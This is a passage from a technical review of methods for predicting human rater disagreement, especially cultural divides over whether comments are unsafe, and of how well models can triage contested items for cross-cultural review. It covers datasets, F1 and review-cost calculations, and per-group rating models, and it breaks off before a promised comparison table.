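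Zhang and Çöltekin predicted the variance of graded ratings on three datasets of about 6,000 to 106,000 comments. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Items with near-perfect agreement got the lowest predicted variance, but the models barely distinguished moderate disagreement from strong disagreement.

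Zhang and Çöltekin also measured polarization, which is closer to a divide between groups. Their opposition index is 1 when half the raters choose the low end of the scale and half the high end, and 0 when at least one end has no raters. For the most polarized items, with an index near 1, the models typically predicted about 0.4. Such items were rare in the training data, and with only about five raters per item, some of the polarization was probably noise.

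On one dataset, the models achieved an F1 of 0.92 at detecting whether an item had any disagreement. Flagging every item would give the same score, because about 85% of the items had some disagreement.

**Soft labels** preserve the whole spread of answers, and predicting them has become a standard task. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a public competition in which teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) entered it and, in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, judged that fine-tuning RoBERTa on these distributions was promising. The competition compares predicted shares with observed ones, which doesn't directly test whether a model ranks the most disputed items highest.

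With few ratings per item, soft labels may not teach a model much about disagreement. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on about 42,000 posts from two hate speech datasets, most with three to five ratings. They hoped the model would be less confident about disputed posts. Training on soft labels lowered its confidence somewhat, but it was still highly confident about many posts that had divided raters. Ranking posts by the entropy of the model's predictions would therefore place these near the bottom.

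Khurana and colleagues therefore tried using disagreement in another way, to decide when a classifier should abstain. A separate model estimates how a crowd would vote on a post. If the classifier's prediction is far from the estimated vote, the classifier abstains, and a person could decide instead. Most versions also make the classifier more likely to abstain when its own prediction is uncertain.

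On hate speech, this method worked about as well as the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the classifier's confidence is low. It worked better on three hate speech datasets that the classifier had not seen in training, although Khurana and colleagues chose the set of raters that gave the best results on each one. It also worked better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which they had about 100 ratings per item. For hate speech, they had to use 24 raters who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. Few safety datasets have that many ratings per item or per rater. Abstention catches the classifier's own mistakes as well as disputed items, so a project that wants only the disputed items would still have to separate them.

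### The triage experiment

Saakyan and colleagues used the yes-or-no form. They took all 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3 and a random sample of 485 unanimously safe ones (those that the majority in every valid quadrant judged safe). They split each class into 310 comments for training, 78 for validation and 97 for the final test.

They fine-tuned two language models on these comments. DeBERTa-Large has 435 million parameters and is designed for tasks such as classification. Gemma-3-4B is a text generator from Google with about 4 billion parameters. They trained each model ten times with different random seeds, because results from so few examples can vary between runs.

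The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are contested, and recall is the share of contested items that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Half of the test comments were sensitive, so a rule that flags every comment has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67.

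| | DeBERTa-Large | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on safe against sensitive comments | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| p-value for the difference from flagging everything | 0.071 | 0.044 |
| Drop in F1 from safe against unsafe comments | About 16% | About 14% |

Only Gemma's result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it would not be after a standard correction for testing two models. Using ten training runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but not the effect of which 97 sensitive comments happened to be in the test.

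The last row comes from a comparison task in which the same kinds of model separated unanimously safe comments from unanimously unsafe ones. They scored roughly 0.85 with the same amount of training data, so comments that only one quadrant finds unsafe are harder to recognize than comments that every quadrant finds unsafe.

Noisy labels may explain part of the drop. If the scores of the comments labelled sensitive are right, about a third of those comments are mislabelled. A perfect detector of true cultural sensitivity would then flag only two thirds of them, so its F1 would be about 0.8 even with no false alarms.

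Saakyan and colleagues also tested each model on the other task. Models trained to separate safe from sensitive comments did better than chance at separating safe from unsafe ones, but models trained on safe and unsafe comments could not find the sensitive ones. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that models learn a richer notion of what is unsafe from sensitive examples.

The one-way transfer may have a simpler explanation that doesn't require the models to have learned anything about culture. Suppose they learned only how offensive a comment is, and sensitive comments mostly lie between safe and unsafe ones in offensiveness. A model trained on safe and sensitive comments would set a low cut-off, so clearly unsafe comments would be above it too. A model trained on safe and unsafe comments would set a higher cut-off, and many sensitive comments would fall below it.

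The test can't rule this out, because its safe comments probably drew fewer objections overall than its sensitive ones. A better comparison would match each sensitive comment with one that has the same share of unsafe votes, but spread evenly across the quadrants. A model that could still tell the two kinds of comment apart would have learned something about which groups object.

### What an F1 of 0.72 means for a review queue

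Half of the comments in the test were sensitive, compared with only 10.9% in the whole of D3. At that lower rate, a dataset of 10,000 similar items would contain about 1,090 contested ones. A triage model's recall determines how many of these it would find. Its false alarm rate, the share of the remaining items that it flags by mistake, determines how many other items reviewers would have to check.

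Saakyan and colleagues report neither rate, and many combinations of the two give the same F1. The rates in this table are therefore assumptions, and each pair would give an F1 of 0.72 on the balanced test.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false alarm rate | Items to review | Contested items found | Compared with random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 1,280 | 654 | 4.7 times as many |
| 75% | 33% | 3,760 | 818 | 2.0 times as many |
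| 90% | 60% | 6,330 | 981 | 1.4 times as many |

In the middle row, the model flags 818 contested items and about 2,940 of the 8,910 uncontested items. People would therefore review about 3,760 items, of which about one in five would be contested. A random selection of the same size would contain about half as many contested items, roughly 410. In the bottom row, people review almost two thirds of the dataset, and the model helps much less.

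Results from a related task are closest to the bottom row. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) trained models on over 315,000 comments, each with at least ten ratings, to predict how evenly raters would split over whether a comment is toxic. When the threshold was set to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, most versions also flagged between 55% and 66% of the others. At the lower end of that range, F1 on a balanced test would be about 0.71, almost the same as in the triage experiment. At that rate, if 1,090 of 10,000 items were contested, people would have to review about 5,900 items to find 927 contested ones, 1.4 times as many as they would find in a random selection of the same size.

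One version appeared to do much better, catching 95% of ambiguous comments while flagging only 40% to 43% of the others. But its flags correlated much more weakly with actual disagreement than those of most other versions, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also measured general disagreement, so their results are only a rough guide to how well a model would find cultural divides.

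F1 can rank triage models in the wrong order. A model that catches 45% of contested items with a 5% false alarm rate has a balanced F1 of only 0.60, less than the 0.67 for flagging everything, which saves no review work. Yet people using the model would review about 940 items and find about 490 contested ones, nearly five times as many as in a random selection of the same size.

Two other measures would show much more directly how useful a model is:

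- **Recall at a fixed budget** is the share of all contested items that people find if they can review only a set number, such as the 1,000 with the highest scores.
- **Precision among the top k** is the share of the k highest-scoring items that are contested.

Both measures use the order of the scores, which determines what people review first. Saakyan and colleagues' classifiers already produce a probability for each comment, so calculating these measures would require a test set with a realistic mix of items but no new ratings.

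### Items that the test left out

These calculations assume that the false alarm rate for unanimously safe comments applies to everything that isn't sensitive, which is probably too optimistic. A real queue also contains items that every quadrant finds unsafe, items that split the quadrants two against two, and items that only one quadrant finds safe. The safe-against-sensitive task included none of these in its training or test data.

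In D3, the majority in Quadrant III (traditional, survival) found 2,646 comments unsafe, but only 289 of them count as culturally sensitive. The test left out the other 2,357, about half of the dataset, because they are neither sensitive nor unanimously safe.

The one-way transfer suggests that the classifier would flag many items of the omitted kinds. Models trained to find sensitive comments could also tell unsafe comments from safe ones, which means they tended to put the unsafe comments in the "sensitive" class. If half of the 10,000 items were of the omitted kinds and the model flagged 75% of them, the same share as for sensitive items, people would have to review about 5,860 items to find the same 818. The yield would fall from 2.0 to 1.3 times that of random review.

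Some of this extra work might be worthwhile, because items that divide the quadrants two against two are also contested. Items that everyone finds unsafe don't need cross-cultural review, since one group of raters could have labelled them correctly. Training the classifier to separate sensitive comments from all others, including unsafe ones, might reduce this problem, but Saakyan and colleagues report no such experiment.

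Ordinary traffic would probably contain a smaller share of both unsafe and contested items. If only 1% of items were contested, a model with 75% recall and a 33% false alarm rate would find more than twice as many contested items as random review of the same number of items. But about 98% of the items it sent to reviewers would be uncontested.

### New datasets and the cost of training labels

A project could avoid collecting its own training labels if a model trained on D3 also worked on other data. Saakyan and colleagues tested their D3 models on CREHate's online posts and DICES-990's chatbot conversations. Neither model reliably found sensitive items in either dataset. Training on all three datasets together did not clearly improve the results.

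These tests were small, with 70 items from CREHate and 36 from DICES-990, so they could have missed a modest ability to generalize. The poor results on CREHate may also reflect who rated it. Only Quadrant III raters find about 60% of D3's sensitive comments unsafe, and CREHate has no raters from that quadrant, so learning what they object to would be of little use there. This doesn't explain the failure on DICES-990, where Quadrant III accounts for most of the sensitive items. The change from single comments to whole conversations with a chatbot may matter more for that dataset. D3 models did little better on the easier task of separating safe from unsafe items in these datasets, except for Gemma on DICES-990, so the difficulty isn't limited to cultural disagreement.

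A project with a new kind of content should therefore expect to need its own labelled sample. Contested items are rare, and the project can't identify them until people from several cultures have rated them. At a prevalence of 10.9%, finding 310 sensitive items for training requires having about 2,850 items rated across cultures. With 30 ratings per item, as in D3, that is 85,500 judgments, which would cost about $38,000 at the 45 cents per judgment that DIVE's raters received. If only 2% of items were contested, the project would need to have 15,500 items rated.

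Validation and test items raise the total to review at D3's prevalence from 2,850 to about 4,450, which is nearly half of a 10,000-item dataset. Reviewing them finds about 485 contested items but limits how much review the model can save. With 75% recall and a 33% false alarm rate on the remaining items, the project would review about 6,540 items in total and find 939 contested ones. Random review would need about 8,610 items to find as many, so the model saves 24%. With 90% recall and a 60% false alarm rate, it saves 16%.

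The reduction in reviews grows with the size of the dataset, because the labelled sample requires the same number of reviews regardless. With 100,000 items and the more favourable pair of rates, the project would need 47% fewer reviews than with random selection. These figures still assume that the omitted kinds of item cause no more false alarms than safe items do.

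## Is it better to predict each group's rating and compare them?

A model can estimate how likely each group, or each individual rater, is to call an item unsafe, and the project can then calculate how far apart the estimates are. If this worked well, the project would know both that an item is contested and which groups disagree about it, whereas a direct classifier's single score doesn't show who would object. So far, however, models have been better at estimating how people in general would rate an item than at estimating how one group's rating would differ from another's.

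### Turning predicted ratings into a disagreement score

Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the raters, and that a member of the group calls the item unsafe with probability $p_g$. The overall probability $\bar p$ is the weighted average of the groups' probabilities, and the variance of the votes splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\, p_g(1-p_g)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(p_g-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

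Here are two invented items, each rated by two groups of equal size:

| | Group A says unsafe | Group B says unsafe | Total variance | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a saint | 10% | 70% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Crude insult | 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

With two equal groups, the between-group part is $(p_A - p_B)^2/4$, so a project can rank items by the size of the predicted gap. To find culturally sensitive items as Saakyan and colleagues define them, it would predict $H$ for each quadrant and put the predictions into the formula for $S$.

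Both calculations compare predictions, and a comparison contains the errors of everything in it. If the typical errors for the two groups are $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the typical error in the gap is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

If the predicted ratings for two groups each have a typical error of 0.15, and those errors are uncorrelated, the predicted gap has a typical error of 0.21. The joke about a saint would still stand out, but a true gap of 0.2 would be hard to tell from no gap.

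Correlated errors affect the predicted gap less. If the model underestimates the severity of a comment, both predictions will be too low, and much of the error cancels when they are subtracted. With a correlation of 0.8, the typical error in the gap falls to 0.09. But the two predictions can also be close together because the model ignores the groups, in which case it predicts no gap for any item.

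Adding groups makes the problem worse. If four quadrants agree completely about an item, and the model's four predictions have independent errors of 0.15, the highest and lowest predictions will still be about 0.31 apart on average. If the model gets each quadrant's majority right 80% of the time, again with independent errors, it will get all four right on only 41% of items.

### Early designs

In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each rater's label separately. A shared encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each rater, called a head, converts them into a predicted label. The variance of the predicted labels measures disagreement. Each head learns only from the items its own rater labelled, so predictions are poor for a rater with few labels, and a new rater has no head.

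Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced the same year, adds demographic information about the raters. The user chooses a jury's make-up, such as six women and six men, and the model predicts how jurors of that kind would vote. It returns the spread of votes and an overall verdict.

Xu and Jurgens write models of this general type as $p(y_{ij} \mid h_i, e_j)$, where $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label for item $i$, and $h_i$ and $e_j$ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the item and the rater. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the total error over the ratings people gave. Raters with similar rating habits can end up with similar embeddings, so the model can apply what it learns about one rater to another.

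In jury learning, the user decides whose opinion matters for each item. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) automated that choice in *When the Majority is Wrong*. One part of their system predicts which group a comment targets. Another uses each rater's demographics and answers to a survey about online content to predict how offensive that rater would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Together, the two parts estimate how members of the targeted group would react.

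Adding the demographics and survey answers reduced the average error on individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69. The average error on the variance among a comment's raters fell from 1.16 to 0.78, which is still large, since the variance is 4 when raters split evenly between 0 and 4. Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand and found that the system had named exactly the right target groups for 58.

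Part of the improvement came from knowing which five people had rated each comment, information that the text-only baseline lacked. A triage model would instead have to predict how a hypothetical panel with members from every group would vote, and compare the predicted votes.

### DEM-MoE

The early designs pass every rater through much the same network. DEM-MoE, which Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, can use different parts of the network for different kinds of rater. It contains small subnetworks called experts, as many as there are demographic groups. The input $x$ joins three embeddings, for the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. A gate calculates a weight $p_j$ for each expert $f_j$, keeps the two or three experts with the highest weights, and adds up their outputs:

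$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j\, f_j(x)$$

A final layer converts $h$ into a predicted rating. Nobody assigns an expert to a group in advance. During training, extra penalties discourage the gate from sending everything to the same few experts and encourage the experts to differ from one another.

Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five baselines, including jury learning and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the average error on individual ratings, broken down by demographic attributes such as race and gender.

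| Task | Items | Raters | Overlap between training and test raters | Result for DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 | 17,172 | 40% | Best on every attribute |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 92% | Best on every attribute except race |
| Doctor-patient communication | 2,230 | 589 | 87% | Best on every attribute except gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 91% | Tied for best on gender and education |
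| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 350 | 123 | 85% | Worse than Llama |

DEM-MoE lost on the one safety dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak relationship between demographics and ratings there, which gives the gate little useful information. Except on toxicity, most raters in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the test mostly measured how well the model predicted those raters' ratings of new items. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether it could predict a group's ratings from those of a few members.

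A model can predict individual ratings more accurately without better estimating the gap between groups. For example, it could reduce its error equally for women and men by estimating each comment's severity more accurately, while its estimate of how women and men differ gets no better.

### DiADEM and its disagreement loss

Training on individual ratings can hide disagreement. Suppose 40% of raters call an item unsafe and the model can't predict which ones. A model trained to minimize error will give every rater a 40% chance of saying "unsafe". Each rater's most likely answer is then "safe", so a project that tallies the predicted answers would count a unanimous vote for "safe".

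Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, address this with DiADEM, a model whose training includes a penalty for getting an item's disagreement wrong. In its simplest form, such a penalty would be

$$(\hat V_i - V_i)^2$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of the ratings that item $i$ received and $\hat V_i$ is the variance of the ratings the model predicts for the same people. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone would then pay a price on every divisive item, even if each separate prediction was reasonable.

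DiADEM also represents each demographic attribute, such as age or race, separately and learns how much weight to give each one. It then combines the rater's representation with the item's, both by placing the two lists of numbers side by side and by multiplying them entry by entry. The multiplication makes it easier for the same attribute to matter for one item and not for another.

Shetty and colleagues tested DiADEM on DICES and on VOICED, a dataset about offensive political content. DiADEM did better than prompted language models and other neural networks. It gave race and age the largest weights on both datasets. On DICES, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.75.

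That is well above the 0.3 to 0.45 that Zhang and Çöltekin got when they predicted the variance of comment ratings directly from text, but this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. DICES has dozens of ratings per conversation, so its disagreement scores are much less noisy, and therefore easier to predict, than those of comments with about five ratings each. The penalty also applies to total variance, so it alone doesn't train the model to distinguish a cultural divide from a general one.

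### SAJ-MTL and additive groups

People often react differently to a comment about their own group. One could give a model a separate head for every pairing of a rater's group with a targeted group, but with 20 groups of each kind that would mean 400 heads, many of them with almost no training data. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, avoid this in their model, SAJ-MTL, by adding the two effects together, which takes only 40 heads. For text $x$, rater group $a$ and target group $t$, the model calculates

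$$z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t, \qquad \text{output} = g_a(z) + g_t(z)$$

Here $h(x)$ represents the text, $e_a$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of the rater's group and the target group, and the matrices $W_a$ and $W_t$ convert these embeddings to the same form as $h(x)$. The heads $g_a$ and $g_t$ belong to those groups, and softmax turns the sum of their outputs into probabilities. Each rating updates only the shared parts of the model and the modules for the two groups involved.

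The separate heads are important for finding contested items. If the model only added a group embedding to the text and passed the result through one shared linear layer, the gap between two groups, measured before softmax, would be the same on every item. The model would describe one group as generally stricter, as the regression of Saakyan and colleagues does. With a head for each group, the gap can depend on the text.

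Gupta and colleagues used two datasets, MHS and KET, with Asian, Black, Latino and White raters. MHS, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, contains posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and people marked which group each post targets. For KET, a model has to detect the targeted group. One baseline adds the rater's group to the text, much as Fleisig and colleagues did, and the other accounts only for the targeted group.

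| Results on MHS | SAJ-MTL | Rater's group added to text | Target group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 when people mark the target | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| F1 when a model detects the target | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Largest difference in recall between groups (people mark the target) | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The F1 scores are averages that give each group equal weight. On KET, a version of SAJ-MTL trained on one combined label per group reached 0.68, compared with 0.60 and 0.56 for the baselines. A version trained on every individual vote did better, although the two versions differed by only about 0.01 on MHS.

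SAJ-MTL can predict how several groups would judge the same post, and a project could use the spread of those predictions to choose items for review. Gupta and colleagues did not test this use. They counted only the prediction for raters from the targeted group, because they considered those raters best placed to judge the harm. Their results show that the model predicts that group's answers better than the baselines do, but not whether it correctly predicts when another group would answer differently.

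### How the LeWiDi competitions score predictions

The 2025 LeWiDi competition had two tasks: predicting soft labels, and a perspectivist task in which a model predicted each rater's answer. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so none was about safety.

*LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that predicts several things together, including an item's spread of answers and each rater's own label. The original version of the system had only an identity number for each rater. The team added background information about the raters and changed the training loss to match the competition's scores more closely. Another entry, *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, also used the raters' demographics and came fourth. Combining several attributes generally helped, but in some cases a single attribute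 worked best.

Neither task's score measures whether a model has found a divide between groups. A model that predicts 40% "unsafe" for both groups would get a perfect soft-label score on the joke about a saint, although the groups are 60 points apart. The perspectivist score would penalize that mistake, but also any failure to predict personal quirks unrelated to group differences. A better test would compare the predicted and actual gaps between groups on each item, using only items with enough ratings from every group.

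### Predicting the four quadrants

Saakyan and colleagues tested the indirect route on 7,119 items from D3, DICES-990 and CREHate. For each item, they asked models to predict whether the majority in each cultural quadrant with valid ratings would find it unsafe. They used about 65% of the items for training, 15% for validation and 20% for testing.

They fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, the same two models as in the triage experiment, ten times each. Many items lacked valid ratings from one or more quadrants, so the training loss skipped the missing answers and averaged over the rest. They also prompted two small reasoning models, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant would.

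The baseline was to answer "unsafe" every time. If a quadrant finds a share $\pi$ of items unsafe, this rule has an F1 of

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In D3, this gives a baseline of 0.75 for Quadrant III (traditional, survival), where $\pi$ is 60%, and 0.54 for Quadrant II (secular, survival), where $\pi$ is 37%.

The models beat this baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. On Quadrants II and IV in D3, every model did about as well as the baseline or worse. These quadrants have valid ratings on the fewest D3 comments, so the fine-tuned models had less to learn from. A lack of training data can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted models needed none and also failed to beat the baseline. The majority ratings may be unreliable, since some depend on only a few people. Gemma is about nine times the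 size of DeBERTa and did no better overall, but Saakyan and colleagues tested only small models, so a much larger one might do better.

Even the successes on DICES-990 and CREHate don't show that the models can predict how the quadrants differ. Suppose two quadrants disagree on 13% of items, roughly the rate in DICES-990. A model that always predicts the same rating for both could get up to 93.5% of the ratings right without identifying any of those items. An F1 above the baseline may only mean that the model identifies content that nearly everyone finds unsafe.

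The triage classifiers, by contrast, did slightly better than their own baseline on D3. Their scores aren't directly comparable with these because their task was easier, with balanced classes and no unanimously unsafe comments. A model could still plausibly identify a contested item without being able to predict who objects to it.

### Why the direction of a split is harder to predict

Jokes about religion and arguments about sexuality often divide raters, so a model can learn from examples to predict disagreement from a comment's subject. To predict the direction of the split, it must also account for how each group would understand the particular comment, which can depend on local history or on who seems to be speaking.

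Suppose that certain religious jokes always divide two groups. On half of them, 90% of group A and 10% of group B object, and on the other half it is the other way round. If the text contains no clue about which half a joke belongs to, the most accurate prediction for each group is 50%, and the predicted gap is zero for every joke. A direct classifier would learn that all of these jokes are contested. The general rule is

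$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_A - p_B \mid \text{text}\,]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|p_A - p_B| \;\big|\; \text{text}\,\bigr]$$

Opposite gaps cancel when a model predicts each group's average rating, but not when it predicts the size of the gap. Predicting the ratings first therefore underestimates disagreement between groups. Raghu and colleagues proved the opposite for doctors, where predicting the grades first overestimates disagreement.

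Chance can also make the direct route look better than it is. The rule for culturally sensitive items mistakenly flags many items when every group is evenly split. Which group's panel ends up on the unsafe side is then random, so no model could predict it. But a direct classifier can learn to recognize items that split every group evenly, and it will be scored as correct on each one that the rule has mistakenly flagged. A model that predicts quadrant ratings can't improve its score this way.

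Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested the direction of disagreement more directly, using D3, DICES and POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from the United States. They treat each person's rating as the sum of three parts:

$$y = c(x) + \delta(x, z) + \varepsilon$$

The baseline $c(x)$ is the share of all raters who would find text $x$ offensive, $\delta(x,z)$ is the shift for someone with demographic profile $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation particular to that person. Subtracting one group's average from another's cancels the baseline and leaves only the difference between the two shifts. A better estimate of the baseline therefore doesn't improve the estimate of the gap between groups.

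Wang and colleagues had language models, some prompted and some fine-tuned, state the baseline and the direction of the shift before predicting an individual's rating. To check the shifts on particular items, they first subtracted each group's general tendency to be strict or lenient, because a model can get many directions right just by knowing which group is stricter overall. Japanese raters in D3 generally found less content offensive than other raters did, but in one case a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would object to a comment about a sensitive historical subject, even though most raters accepted the comment.

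Such successes were rare. Only prompted models that reasoned explicitly about the rater's background predicted the direction significantly better than chance, and they beat it by less than 4 percentage points. They were more accurate for larger deviations, which suggests that noise in the ratings partly explains their low accuracy.

The same study roughly compares direct and indirect estimates, though for the whole population rather than the gap between groups. The models either estimated the share of raters who would object or predicted each rater's answer, and the researchers then averaged those answers. The direct estimates had an average squared error of 0.037 to 0.065, depending on the version, while the best error from averaging was 0.075. Averaging was at a disadvantage because each predicted answer had to be yes or no, which discards the model's uncertainty. Predicting a probability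 for each rater might narrow the difference.

### Do models learn about groups or about individuals?

If knowing a rater's demographics does little to help a model predict their rating, predicted differences between groups will be unreliable whatever the design. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much demographics help, using five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and chatbot safety. The datasets contain about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the text alone, or on the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identity number for the rater, or both.

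When the texts were new but the raters had appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions. Rater identity numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to these made no further difference. When the raters were new, neither helped noticeably.

Orlikowski and colleagues then split the raters by whether their combination of age, gender, race and education was unique or common. Almost all of the gain from demographics came from raters with unique combinations. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. Identity numbers helped most on texts that divided raters, where they brought the predicted spread of answers much closer to the actual one.

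The same explanation could account for some of the gains Fleisig and colleagues reported. In their data, fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one person. But this probably doesn't explain all the gains, because a model given only three facts about each rater (race, social media use and whether they consider toxic posts a problem) did as well as one given the full demographics. Zhang and Çöltekin argue in another paper, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, that more detailed attributes explain people's views better. They may be right, but more detail also makes individuals easier to identify, so only a test on new raters could show whether a model had learned about groups.

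All the raters in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues lived in the United States, so country or cultural quadrant could still be more informative than age, gender, race and education are within one country.

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) argue that whether raters' demographics improve predictions depends on the data and the model. They split MHS into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways and measured how much demographics improved the predictions each time. Demographics tended to help more when raters mostly agreed in the training data but disagreed in the test data, when there was more training data, and when the test raters' demographic combinations had also appeared in training. The link with disagreement in the test data largely disappeared when they removed "unclear" answers, presumably because this also removed many borderline judgments.

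These are correlations, and most were weak. In the version with three answers, the gain from demographics had a correlation of −0.32 with disagreement in the training data and 0.26 with disagreement in the test data. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for triage, because models learn least about demographics from training data like D3, whose creators deliberately included comments that had split earlier raters.

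Cai and Zafarani's own model uses demographics only when the text leaves it unsure. A text-only classifier makes the initial prediction $z^{\text{text}}$, and the demographics supply a correction $r$:

$$z = z^{\text{text}} + \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the entropy of the text-only prediction and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When the classifier is confident, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the correction has little effect. The threshold $\tau$ sets how uncertain the classifier must be before the correction has a substantial effect, and $T$ sets how gradually that effect grows with uncertainty.

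The performance measure was AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen "hateful" or "offensive" rating above a randomly chosen negative one. With the better of two text encoders, the correction raised AUC from 71.6% to 75.7% on POPQUORN, but only from 87.1% to 87.4% on MHS. The gains were largest on comments that divided raters, and the correction could make predictions worse when everyone agreed.

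Cai and Zafarani point out that POPQUORN has few training comments and a great deal of disagreement, which leaves more for demographics to explain. But the raters in the POPQUORN test had also appeared in training, while those in the MHS test were new. The larger gain therefore occurred where the model could have recognized individuals from their profiles. Cai and Zafarani showed that assigning raters the wrong demographics removes the benefit, but this doesn't rule out recognition, because shuffling the profiles would also stop a model from recognizing individuals.

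**Averaging reveals small effects.** Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same item, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. These small effects help explain why demographics hardly improve predictions of one person's rating.

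They argue that such tests underestimate what the models have learned, because individual quirks hide small improvements. If 40% of people object to an item, the variance of a single vote is 0.24, so a reduction of 0.01 in a model's squared error is hard to notice. The average of ten independent votes has a variance of only 0.024, which makes the same improvement easier to notice. When prompted models reasoned about demographics, their accuracy on individuals barely changed (58.8%, against 58.7% without demographics), but their squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for group averages and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the average of all raters.

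Demographics helped more on high-disagreement items, which are those that 40% to 60% of raters found offensive. Demographics reduced the average error in a prompted model's estimate of the overall share by 0.052 on these items and by 0.019 on others.

This looks encouraging for triage, but much of the benefit may come from a general reminder that people differ. Without demographics, models predicted that fewer than 10% of raters would object for 37% of the items, when this was true of only 17%. Giving the models a rater's profile and asking them to reason about it reduced the figure to 26%. The less extreme estimates help identify items that divide people in general, but a model can produce them without knowing which group objects, and comparing groups' predicted ratings requires that knowledge.

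The findings on individual raters suggest a version of the indirect route that doesn't depend on demographic patterns. A project could have a fixed panel from several cultures label a large sample, train a model to predict how each member would rate the remaining items, and average the predictions by quadrant. Only the averaging would use group membership. Each panel member would need to label many items. DICES-990 has about 430 ratings per rater, which might be enough, but D3 has only about 36. Each quadrant would also need enough members to represent it, because the model would reproduce the views of those particular people.

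## Can disagreement among language models replace labelled examples?

A direct classifier learns from items that people from several cultures have already rated, and collecting enough of them at D3's prevalence would cost about $38,000. Language models can label the same items for much less. If several models, or one model given several roles, tend to disagree on the items that divide people, a project could use that disagreement to choose which items to send to raters, without training a classifier. Studies from 2026 found that disagreement among models helps identify items on which people disagree in general, but there is much less evidence that it identifies disagreement between cultures.

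### One model in five roles

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five sets of instructions for moderating online comments. The sets focused on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Under each set, the model decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The comments came from MHS, the hate speech corpus that Gupta and colleagues also used. The aim was to identify the quarter of 1,000 test comments whose human ratings varied most.

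The method combines two measurements. One is whether at least four of the five verdicts agree. The other is how similar the justifications are, which a separate model calculates by turning each justification into a list of numbers and comparing all ten pairs. Together they sort the comments into four categories:

| Verdicts | Justifications | Comments | Average disagreement among people (0 to 1) |
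|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four of five agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Three against two | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Three against two | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak expected the last category to contain conflicts of values, because the five versions point to the same features of a comment but weigh them differently. People did disagree most about these comments. The 41 comments in the second row fit the theory less well. Similar reasoning and matching verdicts should indicate an easy case, but people disagreed about these comments more than about those in the first row.

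The next table compares the combined score with some alternatives. AUROC is another name for AUC.
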